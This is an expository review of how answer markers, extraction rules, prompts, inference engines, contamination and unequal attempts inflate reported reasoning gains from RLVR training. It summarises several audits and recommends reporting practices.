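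A better prompt would have achieved much of the gain in strict score without any training. Rewording the request raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, and including a worked example raised it to 55.5%. With those prompts, training added only 20.1 and 16.8 points to the strict score, respectively, while the lenient gain stayed close to 4 points.

An even clearer case is a set of 500 new arithmetic problems, such as sums with brackets. On these, Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score rose from 11.4% before training to 98.4% after, although Math-Verify had already scored it at 98.0% before training.

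The choice of scorer also affects the debate about whether RLVR lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. Researchers often test this by generating many responses to each problem and counting the problems with at least one correct response. Chang and colleagues generated 256 responses per GSM8K problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under the strict scorer, the model gained 49 solved problems after training and lost 5, which looks like a clear improvement in what it can solve. Under Math-Verify, it gained 3 and lost 10, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

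### Changing the marker or dropping it

If the strict gain came mainly from learning to write `####`, it should shrink when the reward no longer depends on the marker. Chang and colleagues tested this by rewarding a correct answer wherever it appeared. Averaged over three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict gain fell 88%, from 62.7 points to 7.3. That average is rough, because individual runs with the new reward ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9. For SmolLM2, the new reward turned a gain of 31.2 points into a loss of 0.8.

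Another experiment replaced `####` with `\boxed{}` in both the training prompt and the reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B already used boxes when asked, so its accuracy before training was 68.8%, compared with 7.1% for `####`. Both versions finished at about 76%. A paper could therefore report a gain of 69 points or 7 points from training, depending on the marker it used.

SmolLM2 gained about 30 points with either marker. It didn't usually use `\boxed{}` or `####` before this training, so it had as much formatting to learn with one as with the other. The size of the effect therefore depends on how familiar the model is with the marker, and `####` isn't inherently worse.

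Qwen2.5-1.5B showed almost the same pattern with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the pattern persisted in a longer training run. After 300 steps, the box version's gain was still 88% smaller than the `####` version's. But the lenient gain grew from 1.7 points at step 100 to 5.2 at step 300, so training also improved something besides use of the marker.

### Asking for the other marker

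A model trained to use one marker may no longer use another when a prompt asks for it. To test this, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B five times with each marker, using a different random seed for each pair of runs. They then prompted every trained model for each of the two markers and measured how often it put a number, right or wrong, in the requested place. The table shows the results when the requested marker differed from the one used in training.

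| Run | Trained on boxes, asked for `####` | Trained on `####`, asked for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 60.1% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 21.1% | 99.9% |

In four of the five runs, box training reduced compliance with the `####` request by 35 to 74 points. Nearly all the noncompliant responses had a box instead. The pattern was the same for two rewordings of the request, tested on 300 problems. Compliance fell in the same four runs both times and rose in run 3, for reasons that remain unknown.

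Training on `####` did not cause the same damage, as those models still used boxes almost every time a prompt asked for one. Qwen models tend to box their answers even without this training. Box training may have strengthened that tendency, and `####` training didn't remove it.

In run 1, the box-trained model's accuracy rose from 91.7% to 92.3% when the prompt asked for a box, but its strict score fell from 77.7% to 56.4% when the prompt asked for `####`. A developer who tests only the marker used in training would miss this drop. The model could still do the arithmetic. Across the five pairs, the marker requested in the prompt greatly changed the gap in strict scores between box-trained and `####`-trained models, but it had almost no effect on the gap when Math-Verify was applied to the whole response.

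### Changing only the last line

RLVR changes many things about a model's responses at once, so Chang and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. They made two training sets from the same 7,377 GSM8K solutions, identical except for the final answer marker. The training prompts contained only the question, without format instructions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on each set and tested both on 500 problems.

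In the first of three runs, the `####`-trained model scored 53.8% under the strict scorer when asked for `####` and zero when asked for a box. Under a lenient scorer, its responses to the request for a box scored 56.2%. The box-trained model showed the reverse pattern, scoring 55.6% when asked for a box and 0.1% when asked for `####`.

Before this training, the model scored 55.9 points higher when the prompt asked for a boxed answer than when it asked for a `####` answer. Training on the `####` solutions reversed the gap, so that the model scored 53.5 points higher with the `####` prompt, averaged over the three runs. Training on the boxed solutions left the original gap almost unchanged. Since the two sets of solutions differed only in the marker, the marker must have caused the reversal.

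Both versions also lowered the model's lenient accuracy, from 70% to about 55%, so a model can learn a marker very thoroughly while losing some of its ability to find the answer. The prompt had almost no effect on which marker the model used, but this probably isn't typical of RLVR. The model was trained for two passes on thousands of solutions that all ended the same way, with prompts that never mentioned format, which strongly favors producing that ending whatever the prompt says.

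### When the marked answer is wrong

The models trained on GSM8K produced unusual results on MATH-500. The table covers Qwen2.5-7B before and after three training runs with `####` as the answer marker. The strict scorer searches for the marker specified in the prompt.

| Version | `####` request, strict | `####` request, Math-Verify | Box request, strict | Box request, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
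| Before training | 53.0% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 75.4% |
| Run 1 | 51.8% | 66.6% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Run 2 | 64.0% | 62.4% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Run 3 | 68.8% | 65.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

With the `####` request, accuracy rises sharply in runs 2 and 3 under the strict scorer but falls by 7 to 11 points in all three runs under Math-Verify. Accuracy barely changes under either scorer with the box request, so the models can still solve about as many problems as before.

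The cause seems to be that every GSM8K answer is an integer. In MATH-500, 320 problems have whole-number answers (zero or above) and 180 have other answers, such as fractions, negative numbers or formulas. On those 180, the model wrote a plain whole number after `####` 3 times before training and 159 times after run 1. Its correct answers after `####` rose from 178 to 246 on the whole-number problems and fell from 87 to 13 on the others.

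This explains the 67 responses described earlier that had the right value in a box and a wrong one after `####`. The untrained model produced only 3 such responses. Training had apparently taught the model to write `####` and what kind of thing to put after it. After run 1, 99.4% of the responses had something after `####`, up from 63.4% before training.

*Same Answer, New Box* reports that Du and colleagues (2026) also found that most of what transferred from GSM8K to MATH-500 was format, and that reinforcement learning in their runs mostly added formatting scaffolding. Chang and colleagues' results with the box request fit this, since scores under Math-Verify changed by only +1.4, −1.6 and +0.6 points.

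### What human readers found

Lenient scorers make mistakes too, so Chang and colleagues had people read 625 of the saved responses. Two readers first recorded each response's committed answer without seeing the answer key or knowing which model had written the response. They compared these answers with the key only after their choices were final. A third reader settled disagreements. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, the first two readers' initial verdicts agreed on 92% to 97% of responses.

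The readers left some responses unresolved, for example when two final answers conflicted. The estimates in the table are therefore ranges, from the least to the most favourable way of counting those responses. The MATH-500 row averages the three `####` runs with the `####` request.

| Model and test | Strict gain | Gain according to readers | 95% interval for readers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | +64.3 | +2.1 to +4.8 | −27.2 to +30.4 |
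| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | +31.3 | +2.4 to +9.8 | −20.1 to +24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | +8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to +6.3 |

The intervals are very wide because the samples are small. Chang and colleagues grouped the responses by which scorers had marked them correct, then read at most 30 from each group on GSM8K and 20 on MATH-500. Even if all 30 sampled responses from a large group are correct, nearly 10% of the group could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. The published intervals are even wider because they are meant to hold for all the groups at once.

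The intervals are narrow enough to show that the strict scorer exaggerated the gain in all three cases. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the exaggeration was at least 33.9 points, more than half of the strict gain. But the intervals don't show that training improved the committed answers, because every interval for the readers' gain includes zero. They also don't show that the 7B model really got worse on MATH-500.

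The central estimates are still useful. On GSM8K, the lenient and Math-Verify gains both fall within the readers' ranges, which is some reason to trust them more than the strict gains. It would take many more readings to tell whether a 4-point gain is real or where it comes from.

### Evidence for gains beyond format

Training on GSM8K also raised the lenient score by about 4 or 5 points in three of the four models. The 95% intervals exclude zero for Qwen2.5-1.5B (2.2 to 7.1 points) and SmolLM2 (2.7 to 7.6 points). OLMo-2-7B improved in all three runs, by 3.5 to 4.4 points under Math-Verify. These gains are much smaller than the gains in the strict score, but 4 points on GSM8K is about 50 more problems solved.

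Training may have produced some of this improvement by making the model's usual solution more likely to appear, without making that solution much better. The main results use responses sampled with some randomness. When OLMo-2 always chose its most likely token, its gains under lenient scoring were 3.2, 1.8 and 1.9 points, and the last two were barely distinguishable from zero. SmolLM2's gain also fell to about 1 point with the reworded prompt or a worked example.

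Format effects nearly vanish when a model already uses the rewarded marker. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems and rewarded boxed answers, which the model wrote in 89.4% of its MATH-500 responses before training. In three runs, the gains were 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points under strict scoring and 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4 points under lenient scoring. The gains were similar under both, but there was very little improvement to measure.

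Training on one format doesn't always make a model worse at another. Before training, OLMo-2-7B followed requests for JSON and for XML more than 97% of the time. Chang and colleagues trained a separate copy on each format, and neither copy became less likely to follow requests for the other format. The conflict between boxes and hash signs may therefore depend on the model strongly preferring one marker and following the other less reliably.

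The results from true rewards are stronger evidence that RLVR can do more than correct the format. In *Spurious Rewards*, the true reward beat the box reward by 15.3 points on MATH-500, and it still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses containing Python received no reward. During the first 150 steps of training with the true reward, the model switched from code to plain language on 160 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 58.1% to 78.1%. With the box reward, it switched on only 11 problems and did worse on them. All of these problems come from MATH-500, so contamination could still have helped with both rewards.

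*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoids that problem with newly generated arithmetic questions that the models can't have seen. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. A reward for a particular wrong answer still requires an answer that the program can read, so it should teach the format about as well as a correct reward does. If the model had improved only by learning the format, both kinds of reward would have produced similar gains.

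## Audits of published reasoning gains

Training experiments show that a change of format can produce a large gain in measured accuracy. To find out how often this happened in papers that other researchers already cite, several groups have checked published claims, either by comparing the figures with other published figures or by retesting the released models.

### Starting scores in seven papers

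In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. The seven include *Spurious Rewards*, three papers that reward a model for being confident, and one that trains a model on a single problem. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than other sources did. In several cases, even the trained model scored below what other sources reported for the untrained one.

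Chandak and colleagues took their comparison figures from the official Qwen releases and from a standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They didn't run any models themselves. Prabhu is an author of both the essay and that evaluation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) later described the essay as an attempted replication that failed to find improvements. That description is wrong, since nobody repeated any training or testing.

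The table shows MATH-500 results for two of the seven papers. The *Spurious Rewards* gains come from the June 2025 version of the paper and differ slightly from those quoted in the essay.

| Model and training | Published score before | Standardized score before | Published score after | Published gain | After minus standardized before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answers rewarded | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
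| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, any box rewarded | 49.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one training problem | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | +37.6 | +21.9 |

The last column compares scores from two different test set-ups, so it does not show a corrected gain. The standardized set-up might raise the trained model's score too. If it added 15 points to every model, the published gains would be right. If training had mainly improved the model's handling of the original set-up, the standardized one would add little to its score, and the last column would be close to the true gain. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the model before and after training in the same set-up.

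The comparison shows that the untrained models can score much higher without any change to their weights. That is enough to support the essay's main argument that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompts and settings. The comparison doesn't show why the published starting scores were low. Chandak and colleagues suggest answer formats, parsing, the cap on response length, a lack of worked examples, and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. They describe their explanations for individual papers as guesses, and acknowledge that it isn't entirely fair to compare a model tested without worked examples to an official score obtained with them.

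One of the seven cases seems to be mainly about answer markers. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarizes the essay's discussion of a paper called *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. According to this secondhand summary, the untrained model often failed to use the format required for GSM8K, and it outscored the trained model when it could box its answers. That would fit the large jump Chang and colleagues saw in an untrained model's score when they changed the marker from `####` to a box. But this result compares set-ups and doesn't measure how many correct answers the original extractor missed.

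For the study with one training problem, the same summary lists an unsuitable temperature as the cause of the low published starting score. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, format correction accounted for 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained. Adding that to the published starting score gives 65.0%, well above the standardized starting score of 51.7%. Unless the format training also improved the model's reasoning, the standardized score was too low as well.

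### How the authors responded

The closest thing to a reply about *Spurious Rewards* is *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a June 2025 post by the same team. The team agrees that scores depend on the prompt, which makes starting scores from different papers hard to compare, but reports that its results hold across several prompts.

Shao and colleagues got the 49.4% score with the official system prompt for Qwen2.5-Math, the standing instructions its developers supply. With their meaningless Latin filler as the prompt, the model scored 68.8%, higher than with either the official prompt or the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation. The 64.3% score is a better estimate of what the model can do than 49.4%, but it is hard to call it the correct starting score when the filler prompt produced a higher one.

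The February 2026 version of the paper reports the same headline gains. Shao and colleagues now add in the abstract that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which is close to what the essay argued. The low starting score weakens this paper less than it weakens papers proposing new training methods, because this paper was already mainly a warning about how easily Qwen models improve.

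Wang and colleagues' final abstract, which separates format correction from the rest of their gain, answers much of the criticism of the single-problem study.

### A standardized re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the models themselves. They first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

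| What changed | Largest difference reported |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which fixes the random choices in a run | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p, a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points on AIME |
| Evaluation framework | 4.5 points on AIME |

They also found that instruction-trained models did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template and worst with no template.

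Variation between seeds matters most on small tests such as AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 can't be right for AIME. With 30 independent problems, the standard deviation between runs is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 points. The 15 is probably the difference between the best and worst of the 20 runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

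Some of the hardware effect may also be due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and scores are averaged over ten runs on each of five identical clusters, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 4 points. The evidence for a framework effect is even weaker. One model scored 22.2% in one framework and 17.7% in another over three runs, a difference of four answers out of 90. The other model scored 26.6% in both.

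They then tested released models in a single set-up, with settings tuned for each model. The table shows some of the results, with the score before training to the left of each arrow.

| Starting model | Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 | 71.5 → 69.2 | 84.9 → 84.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 71.5 → 76.2 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
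| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 44.0 → 52.5 | 51.7 → 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 56.2 → 66.2 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 56.2 → 62.2 | 64.3 → 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 30.0 → 59.5 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 2.5 → 13.2 | 3.3 → 12.0 |

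The size of the remaining gains depends on the starting model. R1-Distill had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and most further reinforcement learning produced little improvement that the researchers could distinguish from noise. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Of the models given this further training, only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across the tests.

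Training Qwen's base models produced much larger gains, including 12 to 22 points on MATH-500 for the Qwen2.5-Math models in the table. Hochlehnert and colleagues call these gains substantial and statistically significant in their text. But they write in the abstract that reinforcement learning gives only modest improvements, and in the caption to their results that there are no meaningful gains. Only the R1-Distill results support wording that strong.

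A standard set-up can also suit one model badly. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score of 3.3% on MATH-500 probably understates its ability, since its instruction-trained version scores 57.5%. In *Same Answer, New Box*, the same base model hit the token limit on 98.7% of the multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, and the common extractor could extract an answer from only 6.7% of its responses. Something similar may have happened on MATH-500, in which case part of the rise to 12.0% could be format gain.

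Hochlehnert and colleagues strongly recommend an extractor that handles parsing problems and a comparison rule that tests for equivalence, because exact string matching can create false gains from formatting. They used this kind of scorer in their own tests but don't report an experiment in which only the extractor changes. Their comparison of frameworks comes closest, but they note that frameworks can also differ in prompt templates and inference software.

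### Published gains outside mathematics

Developers also report gains on general multiple-choice tests after training models on mathematics. Lyu read the papers and available evaluation code for 18 recent releases of reasoning models. Thirteen of the releases included such scores, which Lyu grouped into 17 results by how the developers produced them. For 13 of the 17 results, a program extracted the answer from generated text. One result came from comparing the probabilities of the options, and Lyu found no explanation of the method for the other three.

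Most of these results could therefore include format gain, but the survey doesn't measure how much. Lyu also didn't choose the releases systematically, so the count may not represent the field as a whole.

Some published starting scores look suspiciously low. SimpleRL-Zoo reports that training raised DeepSeek-Math-7B from 22.7% to 45.5% on MMLU. Guessing would give about 25%, so many of the untrained model's responses probably had no readable answer. The reported gain for Mistral-Small-24B is even larger, from 31.7% to 78.8%. These figures don't show whether the models failed to answer or answered in a place the extractor didn't read.

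At least one published gain looks more reliable. The General-Reasoner paper, on another model, reports that the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.8 points higher than the original on MMLU-Pro. Lyu tested the same pair with two prompts. The common extractor gave a gain of 2.4 points with one prompt and a loss of 1.6 with the other, while an extractor that read only boxes gave gains of 15.6 and 25.2.

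### More attempts and more answers

Answer format is only one of several reasons why a measured gain can exceed the improvement in reasoning. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe comparisons in which the trained model gets more attempts at each problem than the base model. Papers often report pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* responses is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each independent attempt,

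pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.2, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 83% of the time. Comparing a base model's single-attempt rate with a trained model's eight-attempt rate would therefore show a 63-point gain even if the two models were identical.

Unequal token limits have a similar effect, since a limit can cut off one model's responses more often than another's. In the papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Researchers who copy a baseline score from another paper may therefore be comparing a model whose responses were cut off with one that had room to finish.

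Tu and colleagues retested trained models and averaged the results over 32 runs. Three of these models also appear in Hochlehnert and colleagues' audit, and the two sets of AIME 2024 results are fairly consistent.

| Model | Published score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

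In Tu and colleagues' full comparison, standardized retesting lowered eight of the 14 published scores and raised the other six. The comparison shows that published scores are unreliable, but it covers only trained models. Measuring how the gains change would require running the same test on the models before training.

A model can also score higher because it attempts more questions. On one set of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave no extractable answer 2,492 times, compared with 63 times for a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. On the questions that both answered, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1% respectively. Tu and colleagues interpret the missing answers as abstentions, but their count includes any answer the extractor failed to read. Some of the difference may therefore come from formatting rather than a real change in behaviour,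 and they acknowledge that the extraction rule affects the numbers.

### Contamination

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training data may have included the MATH-500 problems. Tu and colleagues tested for this by giving models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the correct final answer on 58.0% of MATH-500, compared with 2.8% for a Llama 3 model. Both scored zero on the newer AIME 2025.

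The MATH-500 result is striking because the missing part often contains the question itself. The AIME result is weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only about 9% of those problems given the full text, so solving none from incomplete text isn't surprising.

Contamination affects scores both before and after training, so it doesn't necessarily inflate a gain, but it does if training makes the model more likely to use what it memorized. Shao and colleagues' results could fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for any boxed answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

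Format could produce much the same pattern, because making answers readable helps only on problems the model can solve, and it can solve fewer of the 2025 ones. Based on the starting scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues, a format gain of 10 points on the 2024 test would shrink to about 4 on the 2025 test. That is within the range that Shao and colleagues observed, but each test has only 30 problems, too few to determine whether format is the cause.

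Wu, Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation in *Mirage or Method?* (2026). They tested several surprising claims, including that one training example is enough and that rewards needn't be accurate. Many of these results appeared only when the base model could already solve the test problems given enough attempts. On harder tasks, the unusual methods taught the models little, while standard reinforcement learning still worked. This narrows down where to expect inflated claims, but it doesn't show whether a gain came from better formatting or more consistent reasoning, since both depend on the model already being able to solve the problems.

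### Inference software

The program that runs a model, called an inference engine, can also change the model's score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models with six engines, using the same hardware and prompts. Each engine always chose the most likely next token. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.5% with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine for running models locally.

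Most of that gap came from default settings. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once the model has used them. This is a poor default for arithmetic, where each line repeats numbers from the line before. Turning the penalty off raised accuracy by 11.7 points.

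Another engine, LMDeploy, had also added the extra token and scored 73.5%. Without the token, its score matched those of the other engines, which were all within 0.3 points of one another.

Small numerical differences between engines still matter on smaller tests. A tiny change in a probability can change one token, which may change the rest of the response. On 198 difficult science questions, scores for the same model differed by 3 to 9 points between engines. If an untrained model is tested with one engine and a trained model with another, the comparison could show a gain of that size even if training had no effect.

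### Changing several settings at once

The standardized score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from a different prompt and evaluation program than the published 49.4%, and the sampling settings may differ as well. The 14.9-point gap is the combined effect of everything that changed. To see why it can't be divided up afterwards, suppose that an audit had changed only the prompt and the extractor. These figures are invented:

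| | Strict extractor | Lenient extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 49% | 60% |
| New prompt | 62% | 64% |

Changing the extractor adds 11 points with the old prompt but only 2 with the new one, because the new prompt leads the model to write most of its answers where the strict extractor searches. The two changes recover many of the same answers, so the extractor's contribution depends on which change is made first. A reader who sees only the 49% and 64% scores can't tell whether the extractor affected the result.

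Auditors could isolate the extractor's effect by running the base and trained models with both prompts, saving the four sets of responses, and scoring each set with both extractors. The eight scores would show how the extractor affects the gain under each prompt. Separating the effects of temperature, token limits and inference engines would require more runs.

### Reporting practices

The researchers who ran these audits and re-scoring studies ask for information that would make such errors easier to find. Lyu asks researchers to name the extractor behind every score, report its extraction rate on the base model, and re-score the same outputs with a second extractor. Verma wants every accuracy figure to come with the generation cap, the range of response lengths, the share of responses that hit the cap, and the stopping rules. Chandak and colleagues and Hochlehnert and colleagues call for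 researchers to release model outputs so that others can check a sample by hand, as Chang and colleagues did.

| Practice | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scorer and version | Scores that differ because the rules differ | Mistakes built into the rules |
| Extraction rate for every model | Answers missed more often for one model | Wrong text extracted as the answer |
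| Truncation rate | Solutions cut off by the generation cap | Solutions ended early by a stop string |
| Stored outputs | Scoring mistakes, once someone re-scores them | Effects of a different prompt |
| Second extractor | A gain that depends on the extractor | Mistakes that both extractors make |
| Labelled sample | False credit and missed credit | Faults in the answer key |

Extraction rates should cover the trained model as well as the base model, since Lyu's Llama example showed that training can make answers harder to extract. Of the items in the table, only a labelled sample directly estimates a scorer's accuracy, but it also takes the most work.

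Stored outputs have another use. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each question, which lets readers judge whether a small gain is more than chance. If *b* answers change from wrong to right and *c* change from right to wrong on *n* questions, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

A three-point gain on MATH-500 is a net gain of 15 correct answers. If 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the standard error is about 1 point and the gain is fairly convincing. If the counts were 60 and 45, the standard error is about 2 points and the gain could easily be noise. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two overall accuracies alone.

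These practices don't address every other possible cause of a reported gain. Tu and colleagues also ask for equal numbers of attempts, at least three random seeds, and a contamination test with at least one clean set of problems. Pape and colleagues also ask for the inference engine, its version and its settings.

Papers report their inference software inconsistently. Pape and colleagues used a language model to classify papers from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025 and found 9,018 that ran open models locally. Three quarters linked to code or a project page, but only 3,860 of the 9,018 (43%) had a GitHub repository that listed the software needed to run the code, and such lists don't always give exact versions. Of the 2,257 papers with no link, 36% named the inference engine in the text.

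No one seems to have made a similar count for extraction rates, truncation rates or second extractors. Individual papers vary widely in what they disclose. Hochlehnert and colleagues released their code, prompts and outputs. Verma says every score should come with a truncation rate, but Verma's chapter on JSON leaves these rates out. SimpleRL-Zoo released its models and some evaluation code, but Lyu found no script or question set for its MMLU results, so outsiders can't work out how much of those gains came from format.

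Lyu's paper comes with the scoring code and 8 of its 264 files of model responses. The other 256 were too large for the site that hosts the paper and are available from Lyu on request. Anyone who obtains one of these files can use its published checksum to confirm that it hasn't changed, then re-score the responses on a laptop.
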